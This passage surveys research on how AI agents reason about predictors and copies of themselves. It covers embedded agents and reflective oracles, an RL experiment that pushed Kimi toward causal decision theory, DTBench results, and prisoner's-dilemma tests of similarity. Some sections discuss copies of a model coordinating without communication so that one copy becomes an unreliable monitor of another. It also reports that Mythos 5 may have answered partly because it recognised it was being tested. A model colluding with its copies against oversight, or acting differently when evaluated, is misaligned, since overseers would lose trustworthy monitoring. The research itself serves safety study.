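Watching each other defect convinces the agents that they are copies. They cooperate from the fifth round on, and every further match strengthens that belief. But if policies that always defect make up 20% of the pool, m cannot fall below 0.2 and c cannot rise above 0.36. Two agents that start with α at 0.1 will then defect forever, even though they are copies.

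An unrelated opponent could exploit the agent by defecting in the fifth round too. The opponent would gain only once, because the mismatch would prove that it wasn't a copy. Two-boxers would defect even if they were certain they faced a copy.

### Embedded equilibria

Policies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's policy is the best one by its own beliefs when it conditions on its own acts, and if those beliefs assign the correct probabilities to what happens when all the agents follow their policies. An agent can still be wrong about what would accompany an act it never performs, since it never observes anything that contradicts the belief. As in Spohn's definition, these beliefs are limits of beliefs that give every act positive probability. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore be a subjective embedded equilibrium, just as it can be a dependency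 equilibrium.

In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also agree about what would happen if they performed acts they never perform. They share a probability distribution over the universes that are possible given how the agents are related. Nature might determine this distribution, for instance through kinship, or a designer might do so by making an agent play against itself. To evaluate an unusual act, an agent considers what the others do in the universes where it performs that act. The distribution can hold the other agents' policies fixed, as standard game theory does, so every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some distribution. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria lead to behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces.

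Both definitions assume that each agent chooses separately, given the history. They therefore exclude the dependency equilibrium described earlier, in which Ann and Bob each cooperate half the time and usually make the same choice. To cover such cases, Meulemans and colleagues define a correlated embedded equilibrium, in which each agent receives a private message before it acts. They prove that every dependency equilibrium is a special case. In their proof, a mediator draws a combination of acts from Spohn's joint distribution and tells each player their own act, which the player then carries out.

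Suppose the mediator tells Ann to cooperate, and cooperating is worth 1.5 to her. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, she would still expect Bob to cooperate with probability 0.75 when she considered defecting, so defecting would be worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. In the embedded version, her defecting would be evidence about Bob, so defecting would be worth only 1.5. She has no reason to disobey, because cooperating is worth just as much.

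When agents observe different parts of the same world, their private experiences are correlated and can serve as the messages, so no mediator is needed. This is close to Spohn's story of two criminals whose shared past has linked their expectations. But Spohn justifies cooperation by tracing the correlation to the players' decisions, and Meulemans and colleagues don't require this. They accept a correlation that exists because two AI agents come from the same base model or have independently found the same solution to a task. Under Spohn's own theory, such agents should defect, so Meulemans and colleagues use his equilibrium but justify it evidentially.

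### The grain of truth

The main theorem concerns embedded agents that play an infinitely repeated game and observe all of each other's actions. For any margin ε, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium for the rest of the game. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is exactly optimal given its own beliefs, and its predictions are within ε of the true probabilities. If the agents also started with the same beliefs, their behaviour comes within ε of what some approximate embedded equilibrium would produce.

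The theorem requires each agent to start with some positive credence in the true universe, however small. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. It is enough because a Bayesian agent's expected prediction errors, added up over its whole future, can't exceed the negative logarithm of its starting credence in the truth. If that credence was 1 in 1,024, the total is at most 10 bits, however long the agent runs, so its errors must eventually become negligible. (The agent must also give every possible history some positive probability, or its beliefs conditional on some acts would be undefined.)

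Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a similar theorem in 1993 for agents that treat their own policies as independent of everyone else's. These agents approach a Nash equilibrium, and they defect in the prisoner's dilemma if they care only about the current round. Embedded agents do the same if they start out believing that their own policy carries no information about the others.

The grain of truth requirement is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents that reason in the same way. Suppose Ann's best policy isn't among the policies that Bob considers possible. We can add it to his list, but this may change his beliefs and therefore his own best policy. Ann's list may not include Bob's new policy, and adding it may change her best policy in turn. To stop this regress, we need a set of hypotheses that already contains the policies of the agents who reason with it.

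### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles make such a set possible. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes one that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the same oracle.

A reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the number in the question. This prevents a program from making the oracle wrong by doing the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always return 0 after "yes" and always return 1 after "no". A reflective oracle instead answers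 "yes" half the time, so the program returns 1 half the time and neither answer is false. The man in Death in Damascus reaches a credence of one half for much the same reason.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) show that a program with access to the oracle can carry out the best policy for a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all the environments that such programs can generate. Some of these environments contain other agents of the same kind, so each agent has a grain of truth about the others. Meulemans and colleagues extend the result to embedded agents.

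They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, because a reflective oracle has to assign arbitrary probabilities to programs that never finish running. The new oracle returns the forecasts of one universal predictor, including forecasts about agents that use the oracle. But an agent can consult the oracle only a limited number of times before each act, so the agent can't plan infinitely far ahead. All the agents also have to start with the same credences.

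### Why simplicity suggests similarity

Embedded agents cooperate with their copies only if they take the possibility of copies seriously. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses gives them reason to do so. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing two agents that both follow it takes little more than 1,000 bits, because the policy can be specified once and reused, whereas two unrelated policies of that length take about 2,000. An agent with credences like AIXI's will therefore expect that "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations".

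They prove that under such credences an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, whichever programming language we use to measure simplicity. They also prove that this connection can be arbitrarily strong for some choices of policy and environment. They infer from the saving in length that α should be large and that copies will tend to cooperate.

This last inference is weaker than the theorems. A universe with two copies is far more probable than any particular universe with two unrelated policies of the same length, but there are vastly more universes of the second kind, and together they may outweigh it. The balance depends on the programming language. "Always defect" is also a very short program, so a preference for simplicity gives it a high starting credence. As the 20% example showed, this can stop the agents from ever becoming confident enough to cooperate.

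### From theorem to working systems

Meulemans and colleagues regard embedded agents as an idealized version of agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. A language model predicts the next item in a sequence, whether that is an observation or its own action, so a single model covers both the agent and its surroundings. Many AI agents also share a base model. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that such agents could coordinate with very little communication if they took their similarity into account. This would be unwelcome if one copy was supposed to check the other's work.

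Foundation models only partly resemble embedded agents. An embedded agent updates its beliefs exactly, on one unbroken history, while developers train foundation models by adjusting their weights slightly on batches of separate episodes. Developers then usually train the predictive model further with reinforcement learning, which favours whatever worked in the past and doesn't use the model to anticipate how other agents will change. It is still unknown whether a network trained this way can come close to ideal Bayesian prediction. The convergence theorems also don't cover agents that choose by writing out a chain of reasoning, as many language models now do.

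The idealized agents need an oracle, so no computer could run them. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations will usually lack a grain of truth, and they don't know how much of the theory's benefit would remain. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, whose answers about them are consistent from the start. The team calls this "precomputed consistency". Separately built systems would have to achieve it in another way.

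Even the ideal agents can settle on bad behaviour if they have to learn what is rewarding, rather than knowing the payoffs as they do in the repeated games above. Given suitable beliefs, any deterministic policies then form a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent that always turns left might believe that turning right would show that it is in a universe without rewards, so it never turns right and never discovers its mistake. Ordinary learning agents can also get stuck because they think an untried act would have terrible effects. An embedded agent can get stuck even if it thinks the act is harmless, because it takes the act as a sign of a bad universe. Random exploration would correct such beliefs, but it could also lead an agent to damage itself irreparably.

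This difficulty also affects the comparison with FDT. Meulemans and colleagues hold that an agent's uncertainty about its own policy can replace suppositions about what a function might have returned. This approach works well while the agent is unsure what it will do. As the agent learns its own policy, its credence that it will perform any other act may shrink towards zero, and it then judges those other acts by beliefs it no longer tests.

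The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both possible between copies, and in the example the outcome depends on α and on the pool of policies. An agent doesn't have to be embedded to cooperate, either. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent of the older kind that starts with credence α that its environment copies whatever it does. It begins to cooperate in the same round as the embedded agent, so an observer who saw only their moves couldn't tell them apart. But the older agent falsely believes that its own cooperation causes the other player's.

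## What trained agents learn and what they say

No computer could run an ideal embedded agent, but researchers can study how ordinary training affects how agents deal with predictors and copies. The decision theory that a training method favours may differ from the one the trained model endorses when asked. The model's choices in an actual game may fit neither, so evidence about one of these isn't enough to establish the others.

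### Learning the value of acts

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a self-driving car to introduce environments in which rewards depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on its acts. Suppose a company lets the car choose at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day. The careful days go better, because the car has fewer accidents. But if the company then makes all its cars careful, other drivers will find out and start cutting in front of them, and careful driving will be slower and less safe than it was in the trial.

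They studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward that follows each act, usually choose the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. After each act, the learner moves that act's estimate towards the reward it received.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the learner takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with the same probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5, so the average rewards are:

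- One box: 10p
- Both boxes: 10p + 5

The learner therefore finds that taking both boxes yields 5 more reward, whatever its current policy, and it takes both increasingly often. Its average reward is 5 + 5p, where p is the probability that it takes only one box, so the average falls from 10 when it always takes one box to 5 when it always takes both.

Bell and colleagues study learners whose estimates become accurate and which eventually choose only the acts with the highest estimates. They prove that any policy such a learner settles on is ratifiable, meaning that no other act would be better for an agent with that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. The learner has no concept of causation, but it compares acts while its policy, and so the prediction, stays almost the same. This has the same effect as holding the prediction fixed, as CDT does. A learner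 that stops exploring too soon can get stuck on one-boxing because it never discovers that taking both boxes pays more for a given prediction. It then earns more than a learner that settles on two-boxing.

The outcome is different if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomize unpredictably. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time and the original sums of money, the learner's estimates approach 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. These are the values EDT assigns, so the learner takes one box. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, since a program can choose pseudo-randomly while someone with its code works out the probabilities of its choices.

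Some value-based learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. One common kind of learner takes the act with the highest estimated value except in a small and shrinking fraction of trials, so it never mixes evenly and can't converge. Another kind gives each act a probability that rises with its estimated value, and gradually becomes more sensitive to small differences between the estimates. Bell and colleagues tested this kind on a version of the problem in which a man who meets Death in Aleppo still gets a reward of 5. The ratifiable policy in this version is to go to Aleppo two times in three, and in simulations the learner reliably found it, provided that its sensitivity increased slowly enough.

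Even slow learners can fail in other problems. One example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each move as often as the learner does, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. A learner that has mostly played rock finds that paper does best, so it switches to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. In simulations, learners that took the move they estimated to be best 99% of the time took longer and longer to complete each cycle, so even the overall proportions of the three moves kept changing. On Joyce's account, an agent reaches equilibrium by thinking before it acts, whereas these learners must act to revise their estimates and may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists.

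### Comparing whole policies

Bell and colleagues mention earlier studies of learners that assign values to policies instead of acts. Such learners usually learn the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In the game above, they would compare an average of 10 for always taking one box with 5 for always taking both.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that also compares policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses can't include the complete truth about the world. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, it judges each policy by its result under the worst of them. Suppose one slot machine pays out between 30% and 70% of the time and another between 40% and 80%, and the agent doesn't know how the rates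 vary within those limits. It always plays the second machine, because its lowest possible rate is 40% rather than 30%, even if the first has recently paid more.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability of taking only the opaque box, and a predictor reads this policy with some accuracy. If the accuracy is 90%, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. One-boxing is the better policy whenever the accuracy is above 55%, and in simulations the agent consistently chose the better policy. It also found the best policy in Death in Damascus.

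Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't learn to do this. Its pessimism didn't matter because it had none of the kind of uncertainty that calls for assuming the worst case. It took one box because it let the prediction vary with the policy it was considering. Aryal and colleagues say that this is the correct reason to one-box and that an evidentialist does so for a different one. But an evidentialist would switch to one-boxing at the same 55%, so the test can't be used to tell which reasoning is better.

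A separate experiment tested learning with two machines, where the better-paying one might carry a risk of losing 1,000. When the danger was common, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss compared with the best policy was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that wrongly thought the danger rare lost about 610, but one with the right probabilities did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When the danger really was rare, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6 and the Bayesian agent lost 0.4.

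### Training a language model against its copies

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without first estimating the value of each act. Bell and colleagues didn't study these methods, but in August 2026 *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reported an experiment that used one to train Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI.

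The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. In half the games, a player that cooperated lost one point and gave the other player two. Each player therefore got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it got −1 and the other got 2. The model wrote 16 separate answers for each game. The experimenters scored every answer by its average result against the other 15, then made answers that scored above the group's mean more likely and those below it less likely.

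Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate in a game with these payoffs:

| | Cooperating opponents | Defecting opponents | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that cooperates | 7, for 1 point each | 8, for −1 point each | −1/15 |
| An answer that defects | 8, for 2 points each | 7, for 0 points each | 16/15 |

The group's mean score is 1/2, so training reinforces defection. With these payoffs, the mean always equals the share of answers that cooperate. It falls towards 0 as defection spreads, even though answers that defect score above the mean in every mixed group. If all 16 answers make the same choice, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them.

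In such a game, the model as a whole would get the most reward by always cooperating. But training compares single answers while holding the rest of the group fixed, much as CDT compares acts while holding the copy's choice fixed. Training a model against copies of itself is therefore not enough to reinforce cooperation. The training method would also have to credit each answer for what the same policy does in the other answers.

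The experimenters used 32 games and trained for 70 steps. In one game, two market vendors each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, the players write haikus, and a haiku that mentions a river counts as cooperation. The game descriptions didn't include words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi still recognized the situation. In an early answer about the vendors, it reasoned at length that two identical models would make the same choice, and held its price. In an answer from the end of training, it noted that the other vendor was the same model, but slashed its price because slashing was dominant.

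The training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory. When asked to name the correct theory, it chose CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On a benchmark of attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Of the 24, only 3 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 3 were abstract, so the effect had spread beyond the kind of game in the training. Kimi still answered almost 90% of the factual questions about decision theory correctly.

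The wording of a question could matter as much as the training:

| Kimi's answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma is irrational | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this game | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| CDT is preferable to EDT, given that LessWrong users favour one-boxing about nine to one | 11.8% | 25.4% |

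Posts on LessWrong mostly recommend cooperating, so the trained model's answers to the first two questions conflict. Its reasoning on the second question shifts to the conclusion that cooperation is rational.

### When defection is not a sign of CDT

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two copies with the same instructions can give different answers. What they share is a probability of cooperating. If a copy knows that probability exactly, its own choice tells it nothing more about the other copy, and EDT recommends defecting. If it is unsure of the probability, cooperating is evidence that the probability is high. In the half of Kimi's games where a lone defector got 2, the evidential expected utilities are:

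| What the model believes about its probability of cooperating | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| It is either 0 or 1, with equal credence | 1 | 0 |
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| It is exactly 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, an agent should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3 if the agent itself cooperates and 1/3 if it defects. This correlation is too weak for EDT to recommend cooperation, so a model could defect against a copy for evidential reasons. But the trained Kimi's answer about the vendors uses dominance reasoning, so evidential reasoning isn't a good explanation of it.

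The other half of the games gave a lone defector 10 points instead of 2. If every copy must follow the same policy, the best one is to cooperate 56% of the time, because one copy then collects the large prize fairly often. Even a model that chose the best policy for all its copies would sometimes defect, and training would reinforce those defections. The experimenters make the same point about a prize of 4, for which the best common policy is to cooperate 75% of the time. They suggest that access to a random number generator could help a model follow such a policy accurately.

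The experimenters think it very unlikely that developers will train commercial models on games this close to the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Training on more varied games between agents may push models towards CDT much less strongly, though developers may also do far more of it. Other training might easily reverse the effect. The experiment shows that training can push a model's stated views towards CDT, but the experimenters chose conditions that would make the effect easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of its size in normal development.

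### Testing what models know and what they prefer

Kimi's change of attitude was recorded on DTBench, a benchmark created by a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 are capability questions with objectively correct answers, such as the question of what EDT would recommend in a given case. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model itself recommends one-boxing. Guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. A second expert checked every answer, so a perfect model should score close to 100%.

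Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right. Their index measures how well models reason about questions that experiments can't easily settle. The capability questions count for 20% of it, tests of whether a model's opinions are consistent for another 20%, and rating the quality of arguments for the remaining 60%. The best models are still well below the estimated ceiling at rating arguments. A model may therefore identify almost exactly what each decision theory recommends and still rate the arguments for them only moderately well. The index leaves out the attitude questions because they have no agreed answers.

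Models that do better on the capability questions also tend to reject CDT. The correlation between capability and rejecting CDT is 0.97 among Claude models, 0.55 among OpenAI's models and 0.8 among all the models tested, where 1 means the two rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation. Leaving out the Claude models lowers the overall correlation only to 0.78.

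Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports the same pattern in recent Claude models. Kundu and colleagues quote a similar finding from the company's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic adds that a model understands decision theory better and agrees with EDT more often when it has more computation to think about each question. The benchmark's creators also examined the role of added computation in recent models, but their results were too noisy to interpret.

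Anthropic runs the test because it expects models that favour EDT to be better at cooperating with one another, even without communicating. Such cooperation could make them less reliable as monitors of their own copies. The company also mentions an argument that reinforcement learning should favour CDT, because many algorithms select acts that cause high reward. The Kimi experiment supports this argument for games between copies. But EDT and CDT recommend the same acts in most tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, so training on such tasks may have little effect on which theory a model favours.

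### EDT or FDT?

Agreement with EDT on DTBench doesn't show that a model accepts EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the attitude questions, and the scores measure only agreement with EDT or CDT. The benchmark has few cases like the smoking lesion, because defenders of EDT usually deny that it recommends abstaining in realistic versions. A few questions resemble Parfit's hitchhiker or counterfactual mugging, where an updateless agent chooses differently from an ordinary evidentialist. The benchmark's creators are considering adding more of these to measure updatelessness separately.

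When asked directly which decision theory is correct, models tend to name FDT. In the Kimi experiment, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it 100 times out of 100. Untrained Kimi also preferred FDT and related theories to EDT when it rejected CDT.

Anthropic examined how Mythos 5 reached its answers to the attitude questions. In 102 cases, the model explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave the answer both favoured. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it followed FDT in 10. Its answers therefore matched its own reading of FDT in 100 of the 102 cases, but only the 12 where it thought FDT and EDT disagreed can help show which of the two it was following. No expert had checked what FDT recommends in each case.

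One of the 12 was the case in which an honest researcher asks a trading agent for $100 million. Mythos 5 wrote that paying would only be "managing the news", and refused, as FDT and CDT recommend. But it also recognized the example from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they recommend refusing, and commented on which answer was expected. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have answered this way partly because it recognized that it was being tested.

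The evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 favors FDT is weaker. Cooper, one of the benchmark's creators, examined the questions on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT. There were 17, excluding questions that measure several things at once. In Cooper's judgment, EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain why the model departed from EDT there. One of the 13 was a version of the smoking lesion in which both theories recommend smoking, but the model chose the equivalent of not smoking. FDT and updateless EDT differ from ordinary EDT on only 2 of the 17.

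Cooper had set aside 16 answers to questions that measure more than a preference between theories. One question is whether an AI assistant must warn the programmer when it notices that a program it is checking will train an agent to behave more like a causal decision theorist. Answering "no" counts as agreeing with CDT, but a model could give this answer just because it doesn't think an assistant has such a duty.

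*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal survey in which the leading models all took one box and all chose to smoke. ("Thirder" refers to their answer to a separate puzzle about credences.) This combination fits both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence. It also fits Spohn's theory if the predictor detects the decision itself and a gene causes both the smoking and the cancer. One could distinguish Spohn's theory from FDT by asking whether copies that decide separately should cooperate, which FDT recommends and Spohn's theory doesn't.

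### Why more capable models reject CDT

The simplest explanation for the trend is that CDT is mistaken and better reasoners notice this. The effect of extra thinking time in Anthropic's tests fits this. A rival hypothesis is that all models lean equally towards EDT, and stronger ones are better at working out which answer it recommends. The benchmark's creators tested this by comparing models that understood a particular case equally well. Among them, a model's general ability in decision theory still helped predict its attitude, which counts against the rival hypothesis.

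However, an agent can understand decision theory and still accept CDT. Lewis and Joyce understood the case for one-boxing and still took both boxes. The trained version of Kimi moved towards CDT and still got nearly 90% of the capability questions right. So if more capable models reject CDT because of their reasoning, that reasoning must involve more than knowing what the theories recommend.

Training text is another possible cause. LessWrong contains a lot of writing about decision theory, most of it hostile to CDT, and Mythos 5 had clearly learned some of the literature. Newer models may have seen more of this text or learned it better. Among Anthropic's flagship models, rejecting CDT has a correlation of 0.97 with release date, as high as its correlation with capability. These figures therefore can't show whether the models' views changed because they reasoned better or because Anthropic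 changed its training in some other way.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* also suggests that choosing the option that makes the most money may be easier for a language model than following a more abstract principle. Human raters, whose preferences developers use in training, may have rewarded answers that sound thoughtful and cooperative. Neither idea alone explains why the tendency grows with capability, though more capable models might be better at learning what raters like.

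Deference to other people's opinions could move a model toward either theory. In another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the usual way, but took one when told to ignore the consensus of philosophers and think for itself. Two-boxing was the more popular answer in the philosophers' survey mentioned earlier. On the DTBench question about LessWrong's preference for one-boxing, Kimi sometimes treated the forum's opinion as evidence for EDT, and sometimes dismissed its users as amateurs and chose CDT. A model may also guess what its developer would like to hear. Researchers could measure the effect of deference by varying what models are told about other people's opinions while keeping the decision problem the same.

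### What models do when told they are similar

Kundu and colleagues studied choices in games rather than opinions about theories. They told nine language models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and asked each model ten times at each level what it would do in a prisoner's dilemma. When they didn't mention similarity, every model defected every time except the older GPT-4o, which chose more or less at random throughout.

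Six of the models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at a similarity of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, becoming fully cooperative between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often because it treated the other player's choice as beyond its control, as CDT does. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never at 100%.

Many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They most often assumed that it would otherwise defect, which gives the 50% threshold for cooperating derived earlier for similar agents. A few models assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of their own choice, which gives EDT's threshold of 75%.

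A second language model classified the players' reasons. Maximizing their own payoff was important at every level of similarity, while concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. As the similarity score rose, the players appealed more often to the idea that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion. This suggests that many of them cooperated for broadly evidential reasons rather than out of kindness.

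But the models often failed to account for whether the score was evidence of anything. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated at times even when Kundu and colleagues said only that a score existed but was unavailable. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told the players that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. An evidentialist should ignore such a score because it is not evidence of how the other player will choose. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as it rose. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognized it as noise but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. Some models also cooperated less when the same information was presented as how different the players were instead of how similar.

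Kundu and colleagues then had five models play each other using similarity scores based on their actual answers to various tests. Each player received 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. When the score measured how often the players agreed on a set of very hard academic questions, it was low, and the average payoff was 1.02. When the models instead read each other's answers and explanations for the same questions and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. Judging generously raised each model's payoff because the other players did the same. A player that ignored similarity could have exploited them by defecting.
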